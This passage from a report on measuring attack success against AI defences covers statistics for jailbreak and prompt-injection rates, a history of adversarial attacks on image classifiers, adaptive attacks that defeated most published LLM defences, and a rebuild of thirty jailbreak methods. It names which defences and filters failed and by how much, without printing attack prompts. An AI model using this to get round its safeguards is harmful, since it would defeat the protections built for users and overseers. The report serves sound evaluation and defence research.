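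Real results fall between these extremes. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on 14 scenarios in which the model operates a computer through its screen, again with 200 attempts at each. With extended reasoning, 0.54 per cent of attempts succeeded. At that average rate, the formula predicts at least one success in about nine of the 14 scenarios, but all the successes came from one. The formula also overestimates success against an earlier model, though by less. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections succeeded against that model 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. From the single-attempt rate, the formula predicts 38 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with 100.

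The success rate depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer without safeguards had a success rate of 17.8 per cent with one attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

Estimating each goal's chance separately from a small test has the opposite fault. If all 100 tries at a goal fail, its estimated chance of success per try is zero, and the formula predicts that every later try will fail too, even if the true chance is one in 500. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured the error for three attacks on two models. Predictions made this way from 100 tries per goal missed the actual ASR (of goals) at 1,000 tries by 12 percentage points on average.

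To fix this, they model how difficulty varies across goals, assuming that the chances of success follow a flexible curve called a beta distribution. The share of goals still unbroken after N tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where α is small if many goals have a chance close to zero. If α were 0.5, quadrupling the number of tries would halve the share of unbroken goals. Fitting α to the first 100 tries cut the average error to 1.7 points. The method depends on the curve fitting well, which it doesn't always do. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied it to another repeated-sampling attack, in which a large share of goals remained unbroken after 100 tries. Even with a separate group for goals with no chance of success, the curve fitted the remaining goals badly.

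Which of two attacks does better can depend on how many tries each gets, because attacks differ in how their successes are spread. Feng and colleagues compared random spelling changes with a trained prompt generator on GPT-4.1 mini. The spelling changes did worse with one try but had overtaken the generator by the 15th. At 1,000 tries, they had succeeded on 93 per cent of goals, compared with 75 per cent for the generator.

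Results also depend on how an attack arranges its tries. On the open model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first gave an attack based on nested fiction one answer per goal, and gave a rewriting attack five separate searches of up to five rounds each. The rewriting attack succeeded on 64 per cent of goals and the fiction attack on 32 per cent. They then allowed the fiction attack five answers per goal and cut the rewriting attack to a single search of up to five rounds. This time the fiction attack succeeded on 66 per cent and the rewriting attack on 16 per cent. The rewriting attack had lost starting points as well as tries, so the number of tries alone can't be assumed to explain the reversal. The exact margins are also uncertain, because the tests used only 50 goals and no repeat runs. But either test alone would mislead a reader about which attack was stronger in general.

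### How far chance alone can move a rate

A test set is a sample of the requests that an attacker might make, and another sample would have given a somewhat different rate. If an attack achieves a share *a* of *n* independent goals, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is:

*a* ± 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) ÷ *n*)

An attack that succeeds on 25 of 50 goals has a measured success rate of 50 per cent, with a margin of error of plus or minus 14 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many goals. The difference between two rates is less certain than either rate alone, because both rates can be off. With 50 goals in each test and rates near 50 per cent, the margin on the difference is about 20 points, so a fall from 55 to 45 per cent could easily be chance.

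Larger tests help, but they don't always find a clear difference between models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models using 250 prompts for each. Of the 21 pairs of models, 14 had significantly different success rates and seven did not. Some of those 14 differences may be due to chance. If all the models were equally vulnerable, the threshold for significance would still produce about one false difference in every 20 comparisons, and the paper does not correct for making 21.

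The rough interval breaks down near 0 and 100 per cent. For two successes on 50 goals, it runs from about −1 to 9 per cent, and for no successes it has no width at all, as if the test had proved the model invulnerable. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses the Wilson interval for this reason:

(*a* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

For two successes on 50 goals, the Wilson interval runs from 1.1 to 13.5 per cent. It can't go below zero, and it keeps a sensible width even when the attack never succeeds.

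### What a clean result rules out

Tests with no successful attacks are increasingly common for well-defended systems, but they do not show that the true success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, then *n* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the largest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence. This is very close to 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. No successes in 100 tries rules out true rates above about 3 per cent, and no successes in 1,000 rules out rates above about 0.3 per cent.

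*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to eight widely used safety test sets. For example, a clean result on the 520 requests in AdvBench puts an upper limit of 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174, on the success rate. The table below gives Kaur's figures for how often a vulnerable model would pass such a test by luck.

| True success rate | Chance of no successes in 520 tries | Tries needed to cut that chance to about 5% |
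|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

Kaur disagrees with critics who treat safety benchmarks as nearly worthless, but she also warns against relying on them to rule out rare failures. If a model's failure rate is either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent, seeing no failures in 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent, the same result multiplies those odds by only 1.3. She concludes that no affordable number of fixed prompts is enough to test for rare but catastrophic failures, and that developers need another kind of evidence.

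Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more data. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A test the size of AdvBench has a 23 per cent chance of detecting the same fall. Tests of that size would miss most real improvements between good models, so a finding of "no significant change" is weak evidence that nothing changed.

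All these calculations assume that attempts are independent, but real test sets often contain families of near-identical prompts. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

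Repeated tries at one goal raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's computer-use test involved 2,800 attempts but only 14 scenarios, and every success against Opus 5 came from one scenario. Without that scenario, the measured rate would have been zero. By the Wilson formula, success in one scenario out of 14 is consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 31 per cent of similar scenarios. Kaur makes a related point that a human expert who sends 100 messages, adjusting each to the last reply, has run one trial rather than 100, and that counting each message separately makes a failed attack look like much stronger evidence of safety than it is.

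When no attack in a test succeeds, the 3/*n* limit applies only to further attempts drawn from the same pool, and an attacker can try other kinds of attack.

### What two figures must share

Attack success rates from different years are comparable only if they use the same counting method and the same attempt budget. In Anthropic's results on one prompt-injection benchmark, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 with a probability of 0.5 per cent on one attempt and 5.5 per cent within 15. For the newer Opus 5, the figures were 0.2 and 2.0 per cent. Comparing Opus 4.8's one-attempt rate with Opus 5's 15-attempt rate would make attacks appear to have become four times as successful, when their success rate fell by more than half at both budgets.

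The denominators must match too, and they may not, even when both rates are given per attempt. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the red-team study of Anthropic's models discussed earlier, counts a whole automated search, which sends many messages, as one attempt. On that count, the search succeeded on 8.5 per cent of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 5.0 per cent against Fable 5. But Fable 5 often gave no reply, and among requests that the models answered, the rates were nearly the same, at 10.1 and 9.7 per cent. Refusing to reply is a real defence, so either calculation is reasonable, but a trend line must use the same one throughout.

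Success rates are comparable only if the attackers' goals are equally hard. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing rates across kinds of harm, since one set of requests may be much harder than another. Comparisons across years have the same problem when a benchmark becomes too easy for the models and is replaced. Anthropic stopped reporting one prompt-injection benchmark because its models had scored close to perfect for several releases. It now uses one with new scenarios, so the scores from before and after the switch can't be read as a single trend.

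Success must also be defined the same way for both targets, and the judge's error rates on both must be known. Only the thing under study should have changed. Franco kept the requests, the attack settings and the panel of five judges the same for all three of Anthropic's models, but used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. With 15,652 attempts per target, sampling error can't explain why attacks succeeded three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, but Franco acknowledges that a better attacker might explain part of the difference.

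Even an identical procedure doesn't always make two success rates comparable. If a developer trains a new model on the benchmark's own prompts, deliberately or by accident, the score will improve without the model becoming any safer against other requests. Researchers can correct for some differences in procedure if they have the result of every try at every goal, because they can then recalculate an old success rate for a smaller budget or a different way of counting. Such records are rare, and Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the existing logs lacked the detail they needed.

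## The same defences attacked again with later methods

In 2017, MIT researchers invited others to attack two fixed image classifiers so that attacks could be compared on the same targets. Over the next few years, other teams used later methods to attack dozens of published defences again. Most of this evidence is dated because it concerns image classifiers from 2017 to 2020. In a large 2025 study, researchers used later methods to attack defences of language models again.

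### One network, four years of attacks

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues trained one network to read MNIST's handwritten digits and another to sort CIFAR-10's small colour photographs into ten categories. They used adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. They then invited other researchers to attack the two networks in the *mnist challenge* (2017) and the *cifar10 challenge* (2017).

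Every attacker altered the same 10,000 test images, so none could benefit from an easier sample. They could change each pixel by at most 0.3 of its full range for the digits or 8/255 for the photographs, and could use as much computing time as they liked. The organisers ran the network on the submitted images and published its robust accuracy. Nobody had to judge whether an attack had worked, because every image has a known right answer.

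At first the organisers kept the networks' parameters secret, so attackers had to prepare their images on a substitute network and hope that the alterations also worked on the real one. On the digits, robust accuracy under the best such attack fell from 96.08 per cent in June 2017 to 92.76 per cent in September. The organisers then released the parameters and started a new list for attackers who could inspect the network. Joining the two lists would show a fall of eight percentage points by 2021, but part of it would come from the change in threat model.

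The table gives milestones from the second pair of lists. The last two figures for the photographs come from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, and from the April 2026 RobustBench ranking.

| Network | Date | Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nov 2017 | One gradient step | 96.36 |
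| MNIST | Nov 2017 | 100 steps | 92.52 |
| MNIST | Nov 2017 | 100 steps, 50 random restarts | 89.62 |
| MNIST | Aug 2018 | Best so far | 88.79 |
| MNIST | Oct 2019 | Best so far | 88.32 |
| MNIST | Oct 2020 | Best so far | 88.04 |
| MNIST | Aug 2021 | Best so far | 88.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dec 2017 | One gradient step | 55.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dec 2017 | 20 steps | 47.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Aug 2018 | 20 steps, 10 random restarts | 45.21 |
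| CIFAR-10 | Aug 2018 | Best so far | 44.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mar 2020 | AutoAttack | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Apr 2026 | Best known to RobustBench | 44.04 |

(The table omits an MNIST entry of 88.06 per cent, which the organisers dated 29 February 2019, a day that didn't exist.)

On the digits, the organisers' own strongest attack cut accuracy to 89.62 per cent when the list opened, and the best attack nearly four years later cut it to 88.00 per cent. The difference is 1.62 points, or 162 more misclassified images out of 10,000. The gains shrank every year, with attackers lowering accuracy by 0.83 points by the end of 2018, 0.47 in 2019, 0.28 in 2020 and 0.04, or four images, in 2021. The organisers stopped taking entries in May 2022.

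On the photographs, robust accuracy fell by three percentage points after December 2017 and then levelled off at about 44 per cent. More than half of that fall, 1.83 points, came from running the organisers' own 20-step attack ten times from different random starting points. New ideas account for at most the other 1.17 points.

The figures in these lists could only fall or stay the same. The organisers added an attack if it beat all the earlier ones, or sometimes if it was of a new type, so the lists show the best attack known at each date and leave out an unknown number of failed attacks. That is appropriate for assessing security, but the lists can't show how well a typical new attack did.

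Attackers may have stalled because the remaining images cannot be altered enough to fool the network within the pixel limit, or because they haven't found better methods. For some networks, a mathematical proof can show which is true. Croce and Hein tested another MNIST network, which has a proof that no attack within the limit can reduce its accuracy below 93.32 per cent. AutoAttack reduced it to 93.96 per cent, so future attacks can lower it by at most another 0.64 points. For the network in the challenge, the best evidence is indirect. An attack that searches at random and ignores gradients reduced its accuracy to 88.25 per cent, within a quarter of a point of the best attack on the list. Since such different methods gave nearly the same result, future attacks can probably lower the accuracy only slightly.

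### From one step to a suite of attacks

The biggest drops in the table are between attacks that already existed when the lists opened. Someone who can read a network's parameters can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error. Early attacks calculated the gradient once and changed the whole image in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and keeping the image within the limit. On the digits, increasing the number of steps from one to 100 cut robust accuracy by 3.84 points, and the 50 restarts cut it by another 2.90.

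The same figures give each attack's success rate, meaning the share of correctly classified images that it makes the network misclassify. With no attack, the MNIST network reads 98.53 per cent of the digits correctly. The one-step attack made it misread 2 per cent of those, PGD with restarts made it misread 9 per cent, and the best attack of 2021 made it misread 11 per cent. On the photographs, the success rate was 36 per cent for the one-step attack, 46 per cent for PGD without restarts and 49 per cent for AutoAttack. Attacks on images became more successful, but most of the improvement on these two networks came before the public record began.

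PGD works badly against some defences, and Croce and Hein traced this to two weaknesses. The tester has to choose the step size, and a poor choice can ruin the attack. The usual measure of the network's error can also go flat when the network is very confident, so the attack stalls with no direction to follow and the network looks robust. Croce and Hein wrote two versions of PGD that set their own step size, one of which also uses an error measure less likely to go flat. They combined these with two existing attacks, including the random search mentioned above, to make AutoAttack. An image counts as spoiled if any of the four attacks succeeds. Different attacks are needed because a single attack can fail completely. One classifier got 89.48 per cent of images right under one of the four attacks and none under another.

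Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack, with the same settings each time, on 49 classifiers from recent papers. In 48 cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in the other case the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The median fall was about four points, but 13 classifiers lost more than ten points, and eight of those lost more than 30. They also ran nine tests on classifiers with a random component. All nine results were lower than the published ones, seven of them by more than ten points.

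The retest also changed the ranking of the defences. Seven CIFAR-10 classifiers had published scores above the 47.04 per cent of Madry and colleagues' older network, but were less robust than that network under AutoAttack. One of them dropped from 66.9 per cent to 26.93 per cent. A trend line based on the published scores would have wrongly shown these seven as improvements.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test, and other attacks can be stronger. In March 2020, AutoAttack reduced the MNIST challenge network's accuracy to 88.50 per cent, but the challenge's own list already included an attack that reduced it to 88.13 per cent.

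Defences have improved a great deal on RobustBench's fixed AutoAttack test. The best CIFAR-10 classifier published in 2019 has a robust accuracy of 59.53 per cent, compared with 65.87 per cent for the best from 2020, 71.07 per cent for the best from 2023 and 73.71 per cent for the best from 2024. AutoAttack causes Madry and colleagues' network to misclassify 49 per cent of the photographs it otherwise gets right, compared with 21 per cent for the 2024 leader. The April 2026 ranking has nothing newer than 2024, probably because most of the field had moved on to language models by then.

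RobustBench also lists the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced so far. For 94 of the 98 defended classifiers, that figure is within one percentage point of the AutoAttack result. The exceptions include the classifier with the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28 per cent. It ranks second because a modified attack reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10 per cent.

### Defences that failed a second test

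AutoAttack treats every target alike. Other researchers have taken defences one at a time and designed an adaptive attack for each.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting altered images from the first seven papers on the subject. They first used a strong general-purpose attack that was not designed to evade detectors, and six of the ten did much worse than their developers had believed. They then aimed an attack at each detector and evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as digits.

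One detector's performance depended heavily on whether the attacker knew about it. On the digits, it caught 98.5 per cent of altered images when the attack ignored it. When Carlini and Wagner targeted the detector as well, they succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10 per cent larger on average.

A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) circumvented seven of the nine defences accepted for 2018 by ICLR, a leading conference. Many defences of the time had made gradients useless to an attacker, by design or by accident, without removing the weaknesses that gradients help to find, and the paper introduced three techniques for attacking them. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked the two defences at another conference that were meant to withstand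 attackers with full access, and reduced the accuracy of both to zero.

These three studies are especially useful because each covers a defined group of defences, so the researchers can't have picked the ones that looked weakest. Across the three studies, they defeated 19 of the 21 defences.

By 2020, developers of defences knew they were expected to try adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined. The defences came from three leading conferences, and their developers had all tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against every defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and need careful tuning for each defence, which explains why a developer can make an honest attempt at one and still miss a serious weakness.

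### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise with twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning (training an attacker model by rewarding it for progress), automated search or human attackers. They checked successes by hand because an attack optimised against an automatic judge can produce outputs that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

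Ten of the twelve defences had an ASR (of goals) of 90 per cent or more on at least one model. The attack achieved every goal against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and StruQ, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions. For MetaSecAlign, a model with training similar to StruQ's, the rate rose from a reported 2 per cent to 96 per cent. The two exceptions were PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming text for injections, at 71 per cent, and Data Sentinel, which has a different measure of success. Against Data Sentinel, the attackers got the model to do their task instead of the user's with over 80 per cent accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

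Seven of the defences can be added to different models, and Nasr and colleagues tested them in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark for agents that use tools such as email. The table compares the benchmark's fixed attack template with the adaptive search on two of the models. All figures are ASRs of goals, in per cent.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
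|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

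The template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a useless defence tested on that model with that template would have received a perfect score. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely helped even against the template, which succeeded 28 per cent of the time with Spotlighting and 30 per cent without it. When Nasr and colleagues paired Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, the template succeeded only 1 per cent of the time, but MetaSecAlign alone had already held it to 5 per cent.

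The template attack used a single fixed text, whereas the search attack could query the target up to 800 times per scenario, so some of the gap between them comes from extra tries. But most successful searches needed far fewer queries. The median was 13 on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the highest median for any combination of model and defence was 110.

The defences Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75 per cent to just under 50. With 80 scenarios, that drop is larger than chance would explain. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would remove the difference, but they didn't test this. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, from 74 to 39 per cent.

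People did better than the search. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and at least one of them succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios it shared with the search, which succeeded in 69 per cent of them. Individual attempts succeeded much less often. In one scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1 per cent of submissions worked without a defence and 0.4 per cent worked with MELON. The participants varied widely in skill, so the exact ratio between these two rates means little, but a defence that someone in a large group can beat may still make each attempt much less likely to work.

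### Better attacks or weak original tests

A rise in the attack success rate against a defence from a reported 2 per cent to 96 per cent does not necessarily show that attacks have improved, because the defence may have been just as weak when it was published. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that this was usually the case. They write that later evaluations exposed most of the proposed defences as flawed, often with standard methods that were already available when the defences were published.

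Several of the studies support them. Athalye and Carlini needed only existing techniques to reduce the accuracy of both of their 2018 targets to zero. Six of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested were already weak against an attack that wasn't designed to evade them. Among the language-model defences, the clearest case is RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues attacked it with GCG, a 2023 method, as originally described, and achieved 96 per cent of their goals. Their newer reinforcement-learning attack achieved 98 per cent. RPO came out in 2024, so its developers could have found almost all of this weakness by testing it with GCG.

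Croce and Hein's results show roughly how much of the improvement in attacks came from older methods and how much from new ones. They averaged the robust accuracy of 43 classifiers under different attacks. The average was 54.84 per cent under PGD with the usual measure of error, 50.42 per cent when PGD used a measure that Carlini and Wagner had published in 2017, and 48.53 per cent under the best of Croce and Hein's new attacks. About 70 per cent of the total improvement therefore came from switching to the 2017 measure, which nearly all the defences' developers could have used, since their papers date from 2018 or later. Croce and Hein tried several versions of PGD, however, and the PGD averages are for the version that did best most often. A less experienced developer might have picked a worse one.

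The MadryLab networks give the best estimate of how much attackers improved, because their developers had already tested them with strong attacks. Later attacks gained 1.62 points on one network and three on the other, and some of that came from extra computation. Where defences lost 30 points or more, the original tests had missed a major weakness. Most of the apparent rise in attack success against published image defences after 2017 therefore came from better testing.

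The evidence is mixed. Athalye and colleagues had to develop new techniques to attack some of the 2018 defences. Tramèr and colleagues targeted thirteen defences whose developers had tried to attack their own work, so the developers lacked skill or effort more than awareness.

The effects of careful adaptation and newer models are hardest to separate in the 2025 study. Nasr and colleagues say they needed no fundamentally new attack, only existing ideas carefully adapted. But their search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose and revise attacks, and that model didn't exist when the Spotlighting defence was published in March 2024. An old idea may work much better when a more capable model carries it out. Measuring that effect would require repeating the search with an attacker model from 2024, which Nasr and colleagues didn't do.

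For defences that appeared only months before the study, such as MetaSecAlign in July 2025, better tools are a less likely explanation, because attacks had little time to improve between the 2 per cent result and the 96 per cent result.

### Why language models have no such record

Nobody has run a challenge on a language model like the MNIST challenge, with fixed rules kept for four years. Rando and colleagues argue that this is because the features that made the image record possible are mostly missing for language models.

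Image researchers needed to limit how much an attacker could change the pixels because the right answer depends on the picture. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes the classifier's answer, but it isn't an attack. Jailbreaks don't need this limit because a forbidden answer is forbidden whatever the input. Some researchers even let attackers retrain an open model or remove parts of it, which would make attacking an image classifier trivial because the attacker could train it to be wrong. However, a request to repeat a harmful passage that the user supplied may well work without revealing a meaningful weakness. Rando and colleagues point out that there is no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

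Jailbreak scoring is also easier to defeat than image-classifier scoring. A developer can't make an image classifier more accurate by copying the way its accuracy is measured. But if a model decides whether a jailbreak succeeded, a developer could build the same model into the defence and block every answer it flags. The measured ASR would then be zero by definition, even if many harmful answers got through because the model failed to flag them.

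Image researchers could also rely on programs to find near-worst-case attacks, which makes AutoAttack a useful minimum standard. Text is harder to search because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, and Rando and colleagues note that people still found better attacks than programs did. Programs have since improved. In February 2025 Schwinn and colleagues wrote that automated attacks typically fell well short of complete success even against undefended models. In October Nasr and colleagues' search achieved every goal on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 75 per cent on GPT-5 Mini. Attacks written by AI agents may further narrow the gap between programs and people. But the human competitors had a perfect record, so a failed automated search was still poor evidence of safety.

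Image researchers can test an attack by removing the limit on pixel changes. The attack should then succeed every time, because it may replace the whole picture, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the test. Schwinn and colleagues explain that this check is also unavailable for language models, because attacks on them have no such limit to begin with and still fail on some goals. A low success rate could therefore mean either that the model is strong or that the attack is broken.

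Rando and colleagues discuss a more favourable view of the change, which is that the field looks messier only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. Another view is that jailbreaks may be the simpler problem in principle, since a model has to avoid certain behaviour in every context, while a classifier has to choose correctly among all its categories. But that would make success easier to define only if people could agree on which behaviour is forbidden.

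Rando and colleagues think researchers should keep attacking real systems, because this can reveal urgent dangers even when nobody can measure harm precisely. For tracking progress, they recommend narrow problems with formal rules, such as the earlier limit on pixel changes. Schwinn and colleagues add that researchers should use openly available models and measure one type of harm at a time. Prompt injection on an open model may come closest to meeting these conditions because its success is easier to check, although Nasr and colleagues' competition still needed human judges for some disputed results. Fixed rules would make progress easier to see, but the problem could remain hard. After a decade of work on small changes to pixels, the best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench still gets about a quarter of the images wrong under attack.

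## Jailbreak methods of different years run under one protocol

Jailbreaks have no ongoing contest, but researchers can rebuild old attacks and test them all under one set of rules. Mazeika and colleagues did this for HarmBench in 2024, with 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences. *Jailbreak Foundry* covers a longer period. It tests 30 attacks, from papers dated October 2023 to December 2025, on 10 models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the only judge.

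Published figures can't do this job by themselves. One paper reported that its attack, QueryAttack, achieved 82.2 per cent of goals, and another reported 88.0 per cent for an attack called Past-Tense. In slides for a 2026 conference, *Jailbreak Foundry*'s developers point out that the first figure is for AdvBench requests on GPT-4 and the second for JailbreakBench requests on GPT-4o. The gap of six points therefore doesn't show which attack is stronger. (All the attack success rates in this section are shares of goals, not of attempts.)

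### Thirty rebuilt attacks

Three AI agents rebuilt the attacks. One read the paper and wrote a plan, another turned the plan into code, and a third checked the code against the plan and sent it back if anything was missing. Rebuilding an attack took 28 minutes on average. The agents could also consult the original code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the text of the paper for the other eight. The thirty attacks come from 26 papers, four of which contributed two variants each.

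*Jailbreak Foundry* checked each rebuilt attack by running it on the same requests and target as the original paper, with the same judge where practical, and comparing the two success rates. The rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points higher on average, but this understates the mismatch because higher scores cancel out lower ones. The average gap regardless of direction is about six points, and six of the thirty attacks are off by more than ten.

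When a rebuilt attack's success rate fell more than ten points below the published rate, the developers had an AI agent look for the cause and try to fix it. Attacks that exceeded the published rate got no such review. The extra round cut the average shortfall of the six attacks that went through it from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without it, the overall average would have been a point or two below the published rates instead of slightly above them.

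Small details of the code can greatly affect an attack's success rate. The developers rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code as well. Success rates averaged 66.5 per cent without the code and 86.3 per cent with it. One attack, GTA, succeeded about half the time without the code and every time with it. In another test, the developers replaced the AI model that wrote the plans, and GTA's success rate dropped from 100 to 46 per cent.

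This is a problem for the many papers that rerun older attacks to show that a new one is better. If researchers rebuild the old attack carelessly but tune their own carefully, the new attack will look like progress even if it isn't.

### Published success rates by year

Jailbreak Foundry lists the success rate that each original paper reported, but doesn't average these rates by year. The table below does, with the number of attacks behind each average in brackets. The last column averages the rebuilt attacks' success rates under the same conditions.

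| Year of paper | Reported, all targets (%) | Reported, GPT-4 only (%) | Reported, GPT-4o only (%) | Rebuilt, all targets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 (4) | 54 (3) | 94 (1) | 66 (4) |
| 2024 | 84 (8) | 94 (2) | 80 (6) | 89 (8) |
| 2025 | 89 (18) | 86 (4) | 91 (12) | 86 (18) |

The average success rate in the first column of results rises from 64 per cent to 84 and then 89, but this steady rise disappears when the results are split by target. On GPT-4 the average goes up and then down, and on GPT-4o it goes down and then up.

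The only GPT-4o result listed under 2023 must come from a later revision of its paper. It is for TAP, an attack whose paper was first released in December 2023, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-4o until May 2024. Without TAP, the 2023 average would be 54 per cent and would be based only on GPT-4 results.

The rise in attack success on GPT-4o between 2024 and 2025 depends on one paper, which reported success rates of 68 and 48 per cent for two variants of an attack called SATA in December 2024. The other four attacks on GPT-4o from that year average 91 per cent, the same as the twelve from 2025. The low SATA scores may also reflect the code more than the method, since the rebuilt versions scored 88 and 64 per cent after the agents improved the handling of failed attempts.

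The average success rate of the rebuilt attacks falls slightly, from 89 per cent for the 2024 attacks to 86 per cent for the 2025 ones, but that isn't good evidence of a decline either. The agents had to rebuild six of the 18 attacks from 2025 without the original code, and those six scored an average of six points below their published rates. The other twelve almost exactly matched theirs. With the original code for all 18, the 2025 average would probably have been about the same as the 2024 one.

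### What pushes published rates upwards

Researchers usually publish a new attack because it beats existing ones on some measure, most obviously success rate. An attack that achieved 42 per cent of goals on GPT-4 was published in November 2023. By 2025, several published methods achieved more than 90 per cent on similar models, and a method that achieved 42 would have attracted much less interest. The lowest rate reported in the listed papers was 41.6 per cent for 2023, 48 per cent for 2024 and 72 per cent for 2025. It rose even though the 2025 group has 18 attacks and the 2023 group only four, and larger groups tend to have lower minimums by chance. The minimum may have risen because even the weaker attacks got better, or because researchers stopped publishing weak ones. Published results alone are not enough to separate these explanations, because nobody knows how many failed attacks went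 unpublished.

Selection can also inflate published figures. Suppose ten teams each invent an attack that truly succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and each tests it on 50 requests. Their scores will vary by luck, and the best of the ten will be about 88 per cent on average. If only that team publishes, readers will see a success rate of 88 per cent for an attack whose true rate is 80. The same thing happens when a single team tries ten versions of its method on the test requests and reports only the best.

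The rebuilt attacks show little inflation of this kind. If lucky scores were common, the reruns should have scored clearly lower, but they scored about the same, or perhaps two points lower without the extra round of repairs. However, reruns can only detect luck that doesn't repeat. If researchers had tuned an attack to suit AdvBench and GPT-4o particularly well, rerunning it on the same benchmark and model would still produce a high score.

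Jailbreak Foundry's attacks are also a selective sample. It covers only text attacks that don't need access to a model's internal workings, and only from papers that report results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench. In their slides, its developers mention a collection of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024, whereas their own attacks from 2023 and 2024 come from ten papers. The four attacks from 2023 include PAIR and TAP, which later researchers often use as baselines. A random sample of that year's attacks might well have been weaker, in which case attacks have improved more since then than the table suggests.

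Attack budgets also vary, because Jailbreak Foundry runs each attack with the settings from its own paper. Some attacks send one prompt per goal, while others revise their prompts over many rounds. Past-Tense, for example, can rewrite each request up to twenty times. PAIR and GTA use far more text per goal than attacks such as ReNeLLM and EquaCode, which also do well. Jailbreak Foundry keeps the original settings because a shared budget might cripple methods designed for a larger one. That makes sense for checking whether a published result can be reproduced, but differences in results between attacks partly reflect their budgets.

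Finally, many of the rates are close to their maximum, with half of the thirty papers' figures above 90 per cent. The FlipAttack paper reported a rate of 100 per cent on GPT-4o in October 2024, so none of the twelve attacks on that model in 2025 could have had a higher one.

### Old models in new papers

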